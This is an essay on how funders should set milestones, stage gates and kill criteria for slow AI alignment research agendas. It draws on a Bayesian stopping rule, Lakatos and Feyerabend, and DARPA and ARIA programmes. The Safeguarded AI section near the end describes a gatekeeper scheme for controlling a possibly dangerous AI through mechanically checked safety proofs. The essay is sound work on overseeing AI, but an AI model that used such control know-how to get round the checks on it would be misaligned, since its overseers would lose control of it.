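# Stage gates and kill criteria for stalled AI alignment research agendas

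## What a fair chance means for a research agenda

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and keep doing so as the systems grow more capable. Researchers disagree about how to do this, and their work falls into research agendas, each a connected set of problems and methods that people pursue over years toward one goal. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, a survey by the group Arb Research, lists dozens of agendas, which vary greatly in size. Its compilers estimate that more than 500 full-time staff work on what they call iterative alignment, which means nudging a model's outputs toward the wanted behaviour. The survey counts six research outputs in the year for the learning-theoretic agenda, which seeks a mathematical theory of agents that would define what it means for an AI to be aligned with a person. It counts four for work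 on tiling agents, which studies how a system that modifies itself could avoid becoming unaligned. The compilers spent about two hours on each entry, so the counts are rough.

A minority agenda is one with few researchers and few funders. Much of this work is also pre-paradigmatic, meaning that the field has not yet agreed on its problems, methods or standards of success. The sponsor, the person inside a funding body who chose the agenda and answers for it, cannot use majority opinion to judge whether the money is well spent, because the majority had doubts from the start. Results don't settle the question quickly either, since a sound agenda and a hopeless one can look alike from outside for years. At some point, the funder still has to decide whether the agenda has had a fair chance.

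### Gates, milestones and two kinds of error

Suppose a foundation pays a small group to prove a theorem about self-modifying systems. A milestone is a result the group should reach by a stated date, such as a proof for the simplest case by the end of year two. A stage gate is a planned review between phases, at which the funder releases more money, changes the terms or refuses. The foundation might meet a month after the milestone is due, read whatever proof exists and decide on funding for years three and four. A kill criterion is a condition, written down in advance, under which funding stops. Here it might be that no outside mathematician has verified a proof of any case by the end of year four.

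A funder can use milestones, stage gates or kill criteria without using all three. Many grants have milestones but no consequence for missing them, and a stage gate with no kill criterion leaves reviewers free to approve anything.

The funder can then make two kinds of error. A false stop ends an agenda that would have succeeded with more time. For example, the foundation withdraws in year four, and in year seven another group completes the proof by the same method. A false continuation funds an agenda past the point where its prospects justify the cost. In year twelve, the first group might still be proving variants of the simplest case that nobody outside the group uses. A false continuation is much easier to notice because it leaves budgets and progress reports, while a false stop usually leaves no trace, since nobody carries on the work that would have exposed it.

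### How much silence proves

The economics paper *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Cripps, Keller and Rady, 2003) models this kind of waiting as a choice between a safe option with a known return and a risky one that may be good or bad. A bad risky option never produces a return, and a good one produces none until a breakthrough arrives at a random time. Until then the two look the same, and the decision-maker can judge only by how long they have tried the risky option without a breakthrough. The paper gives research as an example, where the breakthrough might be a crucial proof or a finished paper within a longer research agenda.

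For a funder the model needs two numbers. Let p₀ be the probability, before work begins, that the agenda is viable. Let λ be the yearly rate at which a viable agenda yields a result that the funder can recognise, so that the average wait is 1/λ years. A viable agenda stays silent for t years with probability e^(−λt). An agenda that is not viable stays silent for certain. Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of the evidence under each possibility into a new probability for the possibilities, then gives the belief after t years without a result:

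p(t) = p₀·e^(−λt) / (p₀·e^(−λt) + 1 − p₀)

In terms of odds it is shorter still. Silence multiplies the odds of viability by e^(−λt), and nothing else about those years matters.

Suppose a funder gives an agenda a one-in-five chance of being viable (p₀ = 0.20), and it then produces nothing for four years. If a viable version would produce a result about once a year (λ = 1), the probability falls to 0.005, which nearly settles the question. With λ = 0.25, an average wait of four years, it falls to 0.08. With λ = 0.05, an average wait of twenty years, it falls only to 0.17. At that rate, even a viable agenda would have an 82% chance of producing nothing in four years, so the funder has paid for four years of work and learned almost nothing about whether the idea is any good.

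The word "recognise" matters here because λ depends on the reviewers as well as the research. If the reviewers cannot follow the mathematics, λ is low for them even while the mathematicians make steady progress, and the funder needs better reviewers more than patience. The survey of agendas has the same difficulty. It aims to include early-stage and illegible work but, by its own account, mostly captures work that one can already write a paper on.

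### When to stop paying

A low belief is not yet a reason to stop. A 5% chance of something enormous can be worth a modest grant. Let V be the value of the breakthrough and c the yearly cost, in the same units. Over a short stretch of time dt the funder pays c·dt. The chance of a breakthrough in that stretch is p·λ·dt, because the agenda has to be viable and the result has to arrive just then. The stretch is therefore worth buying when p·λ·V·dt exceeds c·dt, and dividing by dt gives the stopping rule:

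continue while p·λ·V > c

The belief only falls while no results arrive, so once the inequality fails, waiting will not make it true again. The inequality leaves out money already spent. This is the textbook treatment of a sunk cost, meaning money or effort that no present choice can recover, though people routinely find this rule hard to follow in practice.

With V = 100, c = 1 and λ = 0.25, the threshold is p = 1/(0.25 × 100) = 0.04. The odds have to fall by a factor of six, from 1:4 to 1:24, which takes ln 6 / 0.25, or about seven years. The table covers the two other speeds, with the same prior, value and cost.

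| λ | Average wait if viable | Belief after 4 silent years | Belief at which to stop | When funding stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 years | 0.17 | 0.20 | at once |
| 0.25 | 4 years | 0.08 | 0.04 | after about 7 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 0.005 | 0.01 | after about 3 years |

The first row is surprising because the funder should hardly begin funding the slowest agenda, even though silence is the weakest evidence against it. When λ is small, a year without results is weaker evidence, but a year of funding also buys less. Even if it is too early to judge a slow agenda, that is not a reason to fund it. A larger prize can justify funding it. If V rises to 500, the threshold for λ = 0.05 falls to 0.04, the same as in the middle row, but the funder's belief now takes about 36 years to fall that far.

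Suppose a funder applies the seven-year rule to a hundred such agendas, twenty of which are viable. About seventeen of those deliver before the money stops. The funder abandons the other three, in exchange for spending no more than seven years of funding on each of the eighty hopeless ones. Stopping after four years instead would mean abandoning seven viable agendas, and the average net gain per agenda would fall from 10.3 to 8.9. Stopping after ten years would give 9.6. In this example, stopping about three years early lowers the net gain roughly twice as much as stopping about three years late. That ratio depends on the numbers chosen and should not be applied to cases where they are very different.

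The prior matters at least as much as the length of the wait. If only p₀ changes in the middle row, a funder who starts at 0.5 would fund the agenda for nearly thirteen years, one who starts at 0.1 for about four, and a sceptic at 0.05 for less than one, even though all three agree on the evidence, the speed, the prize and the cost. With minority agendas, a good part of the disagreement over whether somebody "gave it enough time" is probably about how likely the idea was to work in the first place, and more time without results will not resolve that.

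### What the rule assumes

The model assumes a constant λ, a single breakthrough worth V, and no discounting of the future. Leaving out discounting is fairly harmless because the cost and the possible breakthrough come at the same time. Discounting would therefore affect only V, since the breakthrough's benefits may be spread over later decades. Cripps and colleagues include a discount rate and reach a similar rule, in which the decision-maker quits when the income she gives up equals the chance of a breakthrough times the value of everything it would bring afterwards.

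Constant λ is the assumption most likely to be wrong, because many theoretical projects need groundwork during which no result could appear. Suppose λ is zero for three years and 0.25 after that. After four years without a result, the belief is 0.16 instead of 0.08, since only the fourth year could have produced one. The stopping rule also fails, because p·λ·V is zero on the first day, which is below the cost, and a funder who applied the inequality literally would never start. Yet the plan is worth funding, since the groundwork costs three units and leads to a project with an expected net gain of about ten. The sensible course is to judge the groundwork and what follows as one purchase, and to put the first gate that could end the agenda after the groundwork.

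λ may also rise because of the work itself. Kudinova (2023) contrasts the standard models, in which a decision-maker surely gives up after enough silence, with one in which she can improve the risky project while she is working on it. If the chance of improvement is high enough, giving up is no longer certain. Researchers who say that they now understand why the first approach failed are making this kind of claim. Sometimes they are right. The funder has to ask for something that shows the improvement, because the same sentence is available to every group that has failed.

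Real agendas produce partial results, good and bad, before any single breakthrough, and each should raise or lower the funder's belief that the agenda will succeed. Milestones help because each is a smaller result with its own, higher λ, so a given period without results is more informative. They also let a funder pay for one phase without committing to the rest. The risk is that the group meets a milestone that has little to do with the breakthrough, which would tell the funder little about whether the breakthrough is likely.

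### Deadlines

Alignment research is meant for AI systems that do not exist yet, and its results may be worth much less if they arrive after people deploy those systems. This deadline shortens the funding period even when an agenda is as promising as before.

The simplest case is a hard cut-off, where a breakthrough is worth 100 until the end of year five and nothing afterwards. The funder in the middle row then stops after five years, with a belief of 0.067, well above the old threshold of 0.04. Developers often need time to put a result into practice. If they need two years, the result has to exist by the end of year three, and the funder stops then, at a belief of 0.11. If the value instead declines in a straight line, from 100 today to zero after ten years, the funder should stop after about four and a half years instead of seven.

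A five-year cut-off hurts slow agendas most. Within five years, a viable agenda with λ = 1 is almost certain to deliver, but the chance is 71% with λ = 0.25 and 22% with λ = 0.05. The slow agenda with the large prize (V = 500), which deserved 36 years, is still worth starting under this cut-off. But when the funder ends it in year five, the probability that it is viable has fallen only from 0.20 to 0.16. The researchers could fairly protest that nobody had tested their idea. The funder would still be right to stop, but wrong to announce that the idea had failed.

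### Other funders and the researchers themselves

So far one funder decides alone and the researchers simply do the work. Relaxing either point pushes toward stopping too soon.

When several funders can all see the results, each has a reason to let the others pay. Cripps and colleagues analyse this as a game, and give people pursuing a common research agenda as one example. In the equilibrium where all players behave alike, they give up at the same level of belief as a lone player would, so adding players does not increase the total amount of experimentation. In the journal version, Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005) report that free-riding keeps experimentation inefficiently low in any equilibrium where the players base their choices only on the current belief. A minority agenda with three lukewarm funders may therefore be tried no more thoroughly than it would be with one.

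Researchers have interests too. In *The Financing of Innovation*, Bergemann and Hege (2001) modelled a project whose leader controls the money and can divert it to private ends. They had start-ups in mind, but they say governments, universities and research foundations face the same problem. Success earns the leader a reward but ends her funding, so to keep her working, the funder has to promise a reward that outweighs the grants she could otherwise keep collecting. As belief that the project can succeed falls, its expected return no longer covers both that reward and the funder's own costs. Funding then slows and eventually stops, earlier than the project's merits alone would justify.

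Bergemann and Hege compare a funder who can observe how the leader uses the money with one who cannot, and find that the project is worth more when the funder cannot. If the leader wastes a year in front of an observant funder, both know that the year taught them nothing about the idea, and she can ask for more money with the same case as before. A funder who cannot observe her lowers its belief in the idea on schedule whatever she did, which commits it to a finite horizon. In the model, this commitment outweighs the loss of information. For a funder, this is an argument for fixing the end date in advance rather than relying on a close relationship to show when to stop. However, the model assumes a leader who would as soon live off the grant as finish, which is a poor description of researchers who badly want the answer.

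### Lakatos, Feyerabend and the missing time limit

Philosophers of science debated how patient to be with a struggling theory well before economists wrote down λ. Imre Lakatos (1922–1974), a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, wanted to explain why good scientists so often keep a theory that the evidence seems to have refuted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives the example of Copernicus. If the Earth circles the Sun, the nearer stars should shift slightly against the farther ones over the year. Nobody observed this shift until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543, because it was too small for earlier instruments to detect. In the terms used above, λ for that result was close to zero until telescopes improved, so the failure to see the shift was almost no evidence against the theory.

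Lakatos therefore judged research programmes rather than single theories. A programme is a sequence of theories that share a hard core of central claims. A protective belt of auxiliary assumptions surrounds the core, and scientists adjust these assumptions when a prediction fails. A programme is progressive if each new theory predicts something new and unexpected and some of those predictions turn out true. It is degenerating if the new theories predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing. Newton's programme was progressive when Halley used it to predict a comet's return 72 years ahead. Lakatos's standard example of degeneration was Marxism, because he thought its followers explained each failed prediction after the event.

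A mathematical agenda in alignment may make no empirical predictions, so the definition does not carry over directly. Lakatos developed a version for such cases when he examined the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's attempt to work out how far facts can confirm a theory. Carnap's problem produced sub-problems, which produced further sub-problems. His followers solved some of them and looked busy, but the work drifted away from the original question and ended in technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Lakatos considered a change of problem healthy if the new problem matters more than the old one, and degenerating if researchers end up solving only problems they created along the way. A reviewer who cannot check every proof can still apply this test to a theoretical agenda by asking the group to trace a path from its latest theorem back to the question it was funded to answer.

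Lakatos's standards set no time limit for judging a research programme. Paul Feyerabend objected to this in "Consolations for the Specialist", an essay in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). What looks like degeneration may be the beginning of a much longer advance, so without a time limit nobody knows when to apply the standards. Feyerabend called standards without a limit a verbal ornament. But any limit is open to the old complaint against judging theories too early: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?"

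Lakatos replied in his 1971 essay "History of Science and its Rational Reconstructions". He offered no time limit and thought the demand for one beside the point. In his view, researchers may rationally stay with a degenerating programme even after a rival overtakes it, provided they admit its poor public record and don't deceive themselves about the size of the risk. But he thought journal editors should reject their papers, since these would mostly restate the position or explain away counter-evidence, and he added that "Research foundations, too, should refuse money." In a footnote he granted that such refusals can be controversial, require common sense as well as rules, and must be open to appeal.

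According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lakatos answered Feyerabend by separating appraisal from advice: the philosopher judges the state of a programme but does not instruct scientists or grant-giving agencies. Yet Lakatos's own sentence about foundations is an instruction. It exposes him to the other half of Feyerabend's argument, that a funder who acts on the appraisal will kill programmes that were about to recover. In 1974 Peter Urbach, working closely with Lakatos, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn showed large differences in scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain, and the environmental programme took the lead. A foundation that followed Lakatos's advice in 1974 would have made a false stop. The encyclopedia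 entry, co-written by a philosopher who published his own answer to Feyerabend in 1976, still calls the dilemma an open problem.

"Why not wait a little longer?" may well be unanswerable for someone who only wants to know whether a programme is scientific. A funder can answer it by comparing the cost of another year, c, with its expected return, p·λ·V, and can do so while admitting that the agenda might yet succeed. This also makes sense of Lakatos's odd division of labour, in which the researcher stays and the foundation leaves. Both can be rational, since they may hold different priors and the foundation can spend the money on something else.

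However, Feyerabend's question returns when the funder can revise the numbers in the rule. A funder who has reached the end of year seven with λ = 0.25 might hear from the researchers that the problem is harder than anyone thought, and lower λ to 0.10. The belief then rises from 0.04 back to 0.11, and the rule allows another year. If somebody adds that the result would be twice as valuable as first assumed, V becomes 200 and the stopping date moves to nearly year sixteen. Each revision may be honest, even though no new result has arrived.

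### What the funder still has to decide

The formula therefore imposes discipline only if the funder chooses its inputs before a period without results begins. The sponsor should first write down the prior next to an estimate from someone who dislikes the agenda, since the gap between the two may account for most of the later argument. λ is easier to discuss as a question: if this agenda were sound, what would it have produced by the end of year three, and who would be able to tell? The researchers are usually best placed to answer, but they also have the most to gain from predicting slow progress. The sponsor should also record the date after which a result would come too late to be useful, and the time others would need to apply it.

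The funder must choose who judges the agenda. The sponsor knows the work but has a stake in it, while an outsider may not recognise a result when it comes. No value of λ settles this choice. The funder must also decide whether stopping means ending the funding immediately or making an exit grant, a final, time-limited payment that lets the group finish, publish or find other support.

The appeal that Lakatos allows also needs conditions. A proof or experiment completed since the review is a good reason to reopen the decision, but a new estimate of how slow the work was always going to be is not.

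## DARPA: programmes that end when they miss their metrics

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, asks for many of these inputs in writing before a programme begins. Its staff choose the problems and pay universities and companies to do all the research. A DARPA programme is a set of research contracts with one goal, a budget and an end date. It is narrower than a research agenda, which may continue elsewhere after DARPA ends a programme.

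### The eight questions

George Heilmeier, DARPA's director from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions for judging proposed programmes. Shortridge (2024) presents them in a short film for the agency, and DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* lists them in full. Researchers must first say, without jargon, what they are trying to do. They must then explain how people do it today and where those methods fall short, what is new in their approach and why it should work, who would care if it did, what the risks are, what it will cost and how long it will take. Finally, they must name the mid-term and final "exams" that would show success.

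The foundation that pays for a theorem about self-modifying systems could use the same list. Its year-two milestone, a proof of the simplest case, would serve as the mid-term exam, and the final exam might be a proof general enough to cover a system that somebody has built. Writing both down forces the researchers to commit to a value of λ. Like any milestone, an exam matters only if failing it has a consequence. The funder can also stop paying after a pass, since the answer to "who cares?" may have become less convincing in the meantime.

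### From exams to gates

DARPA builds the exams into a programme's schedule. DARPA's *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)* (2026), an April 2026 call for proposals on how AI agents should communicate when they do science together, sets out a first phase of 16 months and a second of 18. Each team bids a fixed price of up to $2 million for the first phase and attaches a draft plan for the second. DARPA pays in instalments as the team completes agreed technical steps, and an independent group tests the results. The agency plans to issue instructions for second-phase proposals before month 10 and to make the awards by month 16. Those awards depend on the team's performance, the quality of its new proposal and whether DARPA has the money.

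Researchers call the decision between phases a go/no-go review. It is a stage gate, but it has more than two outcomes. DARPA often starts several teams on one problem and keeps the best. In 2005 its director, Tony Tether, told the House Committee on Science that a supercomputer programme would shortly go down to one team. He would rather have kept two, which would have cost about $70 million more the following year (hearing record, *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.*, 2005). A gate can therefore end a promising approach because of the budget, even if the team has not failed.

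DARPA's programme managers have unusual freedom. In its briefing for the hearing, the House Committee on Science explained that they choose who receives funding and can quickly start, continue or stop a project. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of university computer science, relies on panels of experts, which bring in more views but tend to be more conservative. DARPA's approach is an advantage for a minority agenda because only one manager needs to be convinced.

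That manager, however, usually stays only three to five years according to Tether, or four to six according to the committee, before returning to industry or a university. Suppose a manager spends her first year designing a programme and choosing teams. A three-year programme then ends at about the same time as her term, and whoever decides on a successor programme has no earlier choice of their own to defend. If the programme runs longer, somebody else takes over partway through. Turnover makes false continuations less likely, but it may also mean that the only person at the agency who understood why an agenda was slow has left by the time the agency decides whether to continue it.

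Managers' freedom also depends on the director. In an interview in DARPA's *Dr. Tony Tether*, Tether recalled that office heads largely controlled their own budgets when he arrived in 2001. He moved that control to the director's office, and some office heads left. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has since adopted much of the DARPA model, including the strong programme manager.

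### Liberty Lifter

Liberty Lifter was to be a seaplane that could carry about 77,000 kilograms (170,000 pounds) of cargo, comparable to the US Air Force's C-17 transport jet. According to Aerospace America, DARPA wanted it to operate in waves of up to four metres, fly as high as 10,000 feet above the water and travel much faster than existing sea transport. In 2023 the agency chose two companies, General Atomics and Boeing's subsidiary Aurora Flight Sciences, to produce concepts. A year later it picked Aurora to build a demonstrator by 2027, but it cancelled the programme in 2025.

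Stephen Winchell, who became DARPA's director in May 2025, told an industry conference that the programme had failed to "meet its metrics". Manufacturing and many of the other parts that needed to come together had turned out harder than the agency expected. He did not name the metric or the size of the miss in his reported remarks, so an outsider cannot tell whether DARPA applied a kill criterion it had written in advance or used its judgement about a project in trouble.

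In either case DARPA could stop early because suppliers' prices and component tests reveal serious problems in an aircraft design well before its first flight. A group looking for a theorem may have no comparable evidence, good or bad, to show a reviewer until the proof works or somebody finds a flaw in it.

It was unclear after the cancellation whether DARPA could turn to any comparable technology. Work on moving military cargo low over water continued elsewhere at Regent Craft, a Rhode Island company that was still developing an electric seaglider with $15 million from the Marine Corps.

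Winchell also said that "some 70% of programs don't meet their metrics". This is a director's round number from a talk, and it is not a cancellation rate, since a programme may miss a metric and still run to its planned end. The figure also doesn't show how strongly a miss suggests that the idea behind a programme is unsound. Suppose that 40 of every 100 programmes rest on a sound idea. If 16 of those miss their metrics, along with 54 of the other 60, the total is 70, and a miss lowers the probability that the idea is sound from 0.40 to 0.23. If 24 of the sound ones miss, along with 46 of the others, the total is again 70, but the probability falls only to 0.34. In the second case, stopping every programme that missed would end 24 sound ones along with 46 unsound ones. A funder who copies DARPA's tough metrics should want to know which case applies.

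Winchell said that he encourages DARPA's developers to kill their own programmes when a concept clearly can't progress, and that "iteration" describes this better than "failure". The advice is sensible because the people closest to the work usually see the trouble first. But a manager who can start another programme, and who will leave in a few years anyway, can follow it much more easily than a research group with one idea.

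### Speech understanding: the exam passed, the money refused

In 1971 a group of scientists recommended a five-year programme to build a computer system that could understand connected speech, meaning ordinary sentences spoken without a pause after each word. As Reddy recalls in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, they proposed specific performance goals instead of vague objectives. The system had to accept many speakers and a vocabulary of 1,000 words, with a grammar designed for one constrained task. Its interpretation of the meaning had to be wrong less than 10% of the time, and it had to use about 300 million computer instructions for each second of speech. DARPA accepted the plan. Kube-Dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program*, an online history of the Speech Understanding Research programme, lists the contractors as Carnegie Mellon University, BBN and SDC.

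Harpy, one of the systems from Carnegie Mellon, met the targets in 1976. Its builders compiled every sentence the grammar allowed into a single network of speech sounds, including the different ways people pronounce each word. As somebody spoke, the program compared the incoming sound with the possible next steps in the network. It kept the best match and any paths that matched nearly as well, and dropped the rest, a method now known as beam search. When the speaker stopped, the program returned the sentence along the best remaining path.

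The steering committee reported the results in *Speech understanding systems* (1977). Harpy handled five speakers and a 1,000-word vocabulary, and got 91% of sentences right. If it responded properly to the sentences it recognised, it misunderstood at most 9%, just inside the limit. Five is a modest reading of "many speakers", but the programme had succeeded by the standard the scientists had written five years earlier.

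DARPA nevertheless declined to fund a follow-on programme. The usual explanation is that Harpy was too slow and too narrow to be practical, and the original targets allowed both faults. On a computer that executes a million instructions a second, 300 million instructions take five minutes, so a system could meet the targets and still be useless in conversation. The constrained grammar mattered even more. With a 1,000-word vocabulary, there are 10¹⁵ possible five-word sentences if any word can follow any other, but only about 24 million if the grammar permits 30 words at each point, so a program that does well with such a grammar may be far from working without one.

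Heilmeier may have influenced the refusal, since he was director when the programme ended and was known for pressing AI researchers about military uses, but the dates alone don't prove it. His questions help to explain how the decision could be reasonable. Harpy passed the final evaluation, but the researchers still had a weak answer to the question of what difference their success would make.

The programme's ideas stayed in use after it ended. Later speech recognisers combined beam search through a large network with statistical models that learn from recorded speech, and programs that generate text also use beam search. Hearsay-II, another Carnegie Mellon system in the same programme, introduced the "blackboard", a shared workspace where separate parts of a program post and correct partial guesses, and AI researchers later used it for other problems. Kube-Dojo dates the revival of US government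 funding to the mid-1980s, when a DARPA programme manager, Charles Wayne, organised the work around shared evaluations, so the practice of setting a common numerical test also outlived the programme. In the intervening years IBM paid for its own speech research, and without a second funder of that kind DARPA's refusal would probably have done more harm.

The 1971 targets were clear, ambitious and agreed in advance, but they were not enough to decide what to do in 1976 because they measured how well one system did one task. To decide about the agenda, DARPA needed to know whether the same method would work on harder tasks. A better test might have run Harpy with 30, 100 and 300 permitted words at each point and recorded how quickly its accuracy fell.

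### The dispute over 12-to-18-month reviews

Under Tether, who led DARPA from 2001 to 2009, university computer scientists complained that the gates came too often. Edward Lazowska of the University of Washington and David Patterson of Berkeley made this complaint in a May 2005 *Science* editorial, which the House Committee on Science reprinted. They wrote that DARPA now applied go/no-go reviews to research every 12 to 18 months, kept more of its work secret and placed more limits on the participation of foreign citizens. In their view, these changes discouraged universities from taking part and shifted the agency's work from advancing the leading edge toward turning known results into usable technology.

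DARPA's own figures showed that universities were receiving much less of its computer science money. The table gives the amounts for two fiscal years, in millions of dollars.

| | 2001 | 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| All DARPA computer science | 546 | 583 |
| Universities' part of it | 214 | 123 |
| Universities: high-performance computing | 67 | 14 |
| Universities: intelligent software | 28 | 8 |
| Universities: information security | 20 | 4 |

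The universities' share fell from 39% to 21% while the total rose slightly. If DARPA's categories do not overlap, the three areas at the bottom account for $89 million of the $91 million that universities lost. DARPA said the supercomputer work had moved from research to construction, which companies do, and the software work had similarly matured. It also said much of the security work had become classified, and universities generally don't do classified research. Congress had also ended a controversial programme on terrorism and surveillance that included about $11 million for universities.

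These explanations come from the party under criticism, but they are specific, and none involves a project that failed a go/no-go review. The funding figures are therefore weak evidence of whether frequent reviews did harm, since they show where the money went and the complaint about reviews concerned what researchers dare to attempt.

On that point the critics had a plausible mechanism but little data. A group that faces a review in 18 months will prefer problems that yield something by then. In the model with an average wait of four years (λ = 0.25), an 18-month gate that required the breakthrough itself would stop 69% of viable projects. Milestones can avoid this, but only if the researchers can name a smaller result that matters. William Wulf, then president of the National Academy of Engineering, told the committee that new programmes should last long enough for people to find their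 footing and have "a real chance to succeed or fail". He thought that the best researchers avoid areas that look like fads. He also said that ideas take roughly fifteen years to get from the laboratory to a product, so the damage from stopping too early would not show for a long time.

IEEE Spectrum's *U.S. Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* reports that Tether denied any shift toward near-term research, while Thomas Leighton, an MIT mathematician and co-founder of the internet company Akamai, accused DARPA of abandoning basic research. Tether told the committee that universities received about $450 million a year from DARPA across all fields, or $525 million counting subcontracts. DARPA's budget for basic research had tripled, from $55 million in 1999 to $170 million in 2005. He suggested that the money had moved to projects that combine several disciplines, and cited work on computers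 that learn from their users as plainly long-term. He also objected that the critics never identified what research was going undone.

Wulf later gave examples in writing, including computer security that doesn't depend on guarding a perimeter, and new models of parallel computing. Tether could fairly have asked for a specific project, since these are whole fields. Wulf would have had trouble naming one because false stops leave little trace. Economists who have compared patient with impatient funders have better evidence on the effect of early reviews than either man had in 2005.

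Tether described DARPA as an agency that looks for promising results in basic research, wherever they arise, and takes them to the next stage. Frequent gates suit that job if another funder supports the earlier stage without them. In US computer science that funder was mostly the NSF, and by 2004 its computing directorate could fund only 16% of the proposals it received. A minority agenda in AI alignment may have no such funder, so a foundation that applies DARPA's gates to it may be testing ideas that nobody has yet paid to develop.

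### Metrics for mathematical guarantees

DARPA's current AIQ programme comes close to the concerns of alignment research. *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024) asked for mathematical methods that would guarantee what an AI system can and cannot do. The programme has two kinds of team. One derives mathematical results about how a system's performance on known problems carries over to new ones, and the other tests those results at scale. No organisation may belong to both, so none tests its own results.

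AIQ has two 18-month phases, and each ends with an evaluation. The clearest metric is the one for specific problems: the evaluators hold back part of a test, and the mathematicians must predict the model's performance on it to within 5% of the true value. If a model scores 80% on the hidden problems and the margin is relative, the prediction must fall between 76% and 84%. For whole classes of problems, DARPA asks for correct predictions of a model's responses. In the second phase, the teams must also predict which model will perform best on a given class, for example whether Llama or Phi-2, two openly available language models, is better at logical reasoning. Guessing would get half of these two-model comparisons right, so the evaluators will need many of them. Ten correct guesses in a row would happen about once in a thousand tries.

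SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records a contract dated 15 May 2025 for SRI International, a research institute in California. If SRI's work has kept to the planned eighteen months, which run to November 2026, the first evaluation should fall at about the end of 2026. The software company Kitware announced in December 2025, in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings*, that it had a $3.7 million contract to lead the testing.

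AIQ shows that a funder can set numerical targets for fairly abstract mathematics. As with Harpy's target, a team might meet the 5% target by a route that doesn't lead to the goal. It could fit a curve to past scores and predict the next one well without any theory of why the model succeeds. DARPA guards against this by requiring mathematical results as well as predictions. An accurate forecast of an average score also doesn't rule out the rare failure that a military user would fear most. DARPA does not state in the call what happens to a team that misses the target, so the target is a milestone and the decision at the gate remains a matter of judgement.

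### When the concepts are unsettled

The 5% target is possible because people already agree on what a test score is. In the learning-theoretic agenda, the definition of alignment is one of the results the researchers hope to produce, so a metric written on the first day would have to rest on a provisional one. If the group later found a good reason to abandon that definition, they would miss the metric because they had made progress. They could keep the definition in order to pass, but the funder would then be measuring something that no longer mattered.

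In MATHBAC, where the mathematics is less settled than in AIQ, DARPA leaves part of the scoring until after the work begins. The independent testers settle their scoring rules by month 4 and set each team its own challenge problems by month 7. For the second phase, DARPA gives only "notional" outcomes for now and promises proper scoring rules later. This is a reasonable compromise because the testers write the rules in consultation with DARPA, before most of the results are in. It would not be reasonable if the researchers could rewrite the rules after a disappointing year.

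MATHBAC also requires some teams to build AI agents that rediscover a known scientific law using only literature from before its discovery, and then find a new one. A theory of agents could similarly be required to recover accepted results about simple agents before anyone trusts it on harder cases. Such a test takes few resources and is fairly hard to argue with. It is better at exposing a bad theory than confirming a good one, since a theory may reproduce everything already known and add nothing.

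The most transferable rule is probably that teams must explain their results. DARPA wants a mathematical account of why an approach worked or, "equally importantly", why it did not, and the testers judge the explanation along with the score. A group that misses its target but proves that no method of that kind could reach it gives the funder a good reason to stop and shows other researchers what to avoid. The funder learns much less from a group that can say only that the problem was harder than expected.

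DARPA also uses what it calls a "living metric", comparing the MATHBAC teams with the best rival system available at the time of each test. For AIQ, DARPA named the test models in June 2024, and newer models had overtaken all of them long before the first phase could end. Updating the comparison avoids that problem, but it makes the gate harder for a slow agenda to pass, because rival systems improve while the agenda is still doing its foundational work.

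Even so, DARPA confined MATHBAC to the sciences, partly because they offer a clear way to check an answer. The funder of an alignment theory can't narrow the subject that way without leaving out the concept it is paying for. At the first gate, the funder could still require a definition that handles some case the older ones get wrong, and a critic outside the group who accepts that it does. A target like AIQ's 5% would have to wait until some people were using the definition.

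## ARIA's Safeguarded AI: stopping because the world had moved

In 2025 ARIA, the British agency that copied DARPA's model of strong programme managers, cancelled an £18 million grant before choosing a recipient. The work had not begun, so nobody had missed a milestone. The programme's director had concluded that AI companies would soon produce most of what he had planned to fund.

The programme is called Safeguarded AI. It has a budget of £59 million, started in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027.

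### The gatekeeper

The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, is a software engineer who had spent years on mathematical approaches to AI safety. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, starts from a weakness in how developers test their systems. They put a finite set of questions to a model, or ask skilled people to provoke it into bad behaviour, and release it if they find little wrong. A fault proves that the model is unsafe, but a clean result reveals little about the questions nobody asked. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee covering every situation in a defined range. If I is the set of plausible starting conditions and C is any one of them, the system may go into use only if

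for every C in I: P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p

where p is a limit that people have agreed in advance.

Suppose an electricity company wants an AI to balance supply and demand. Engineers, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen. Dalrymple's sample specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm to somebody who would have been safe if the AI had done nothing. A second AI, perhaps too dangerous to connect to anything, designs a controller and writes a proof that it meets the specification. A small, simple program then checks the proof. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper. Because the check is mechanical, the company doesn't have to trust the AI that found the proof. It still has to trust the engineers' model, because the proof applies to the grid as they described it.

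Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each meant to answer a different objection. Tooling would supply the language for models, specifications and proofs, to answer people who think nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Machine learning would adapt frontier AI systems, the most capable of the day, to write the models and find the proofs, which was meant to counter the claim that provably safe systems could never compete economically. Applications would put a safeguarded system into real use, to answer doubts that anyone would adopt one. He thought success in any one area would make the programme worthwhile.

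He also hoped, more ambitiously, that governments and companies would agree to use frontier AI only behind safeguards of this kind. He thought they might if the approach could make superhuman AI safe within fifteen years and earn more than 5% of the value of unconstrained AI along the way. Under his modelling assumptions, each would then have reason to keep the agreement as long as the others did.

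### Gates before the large grant

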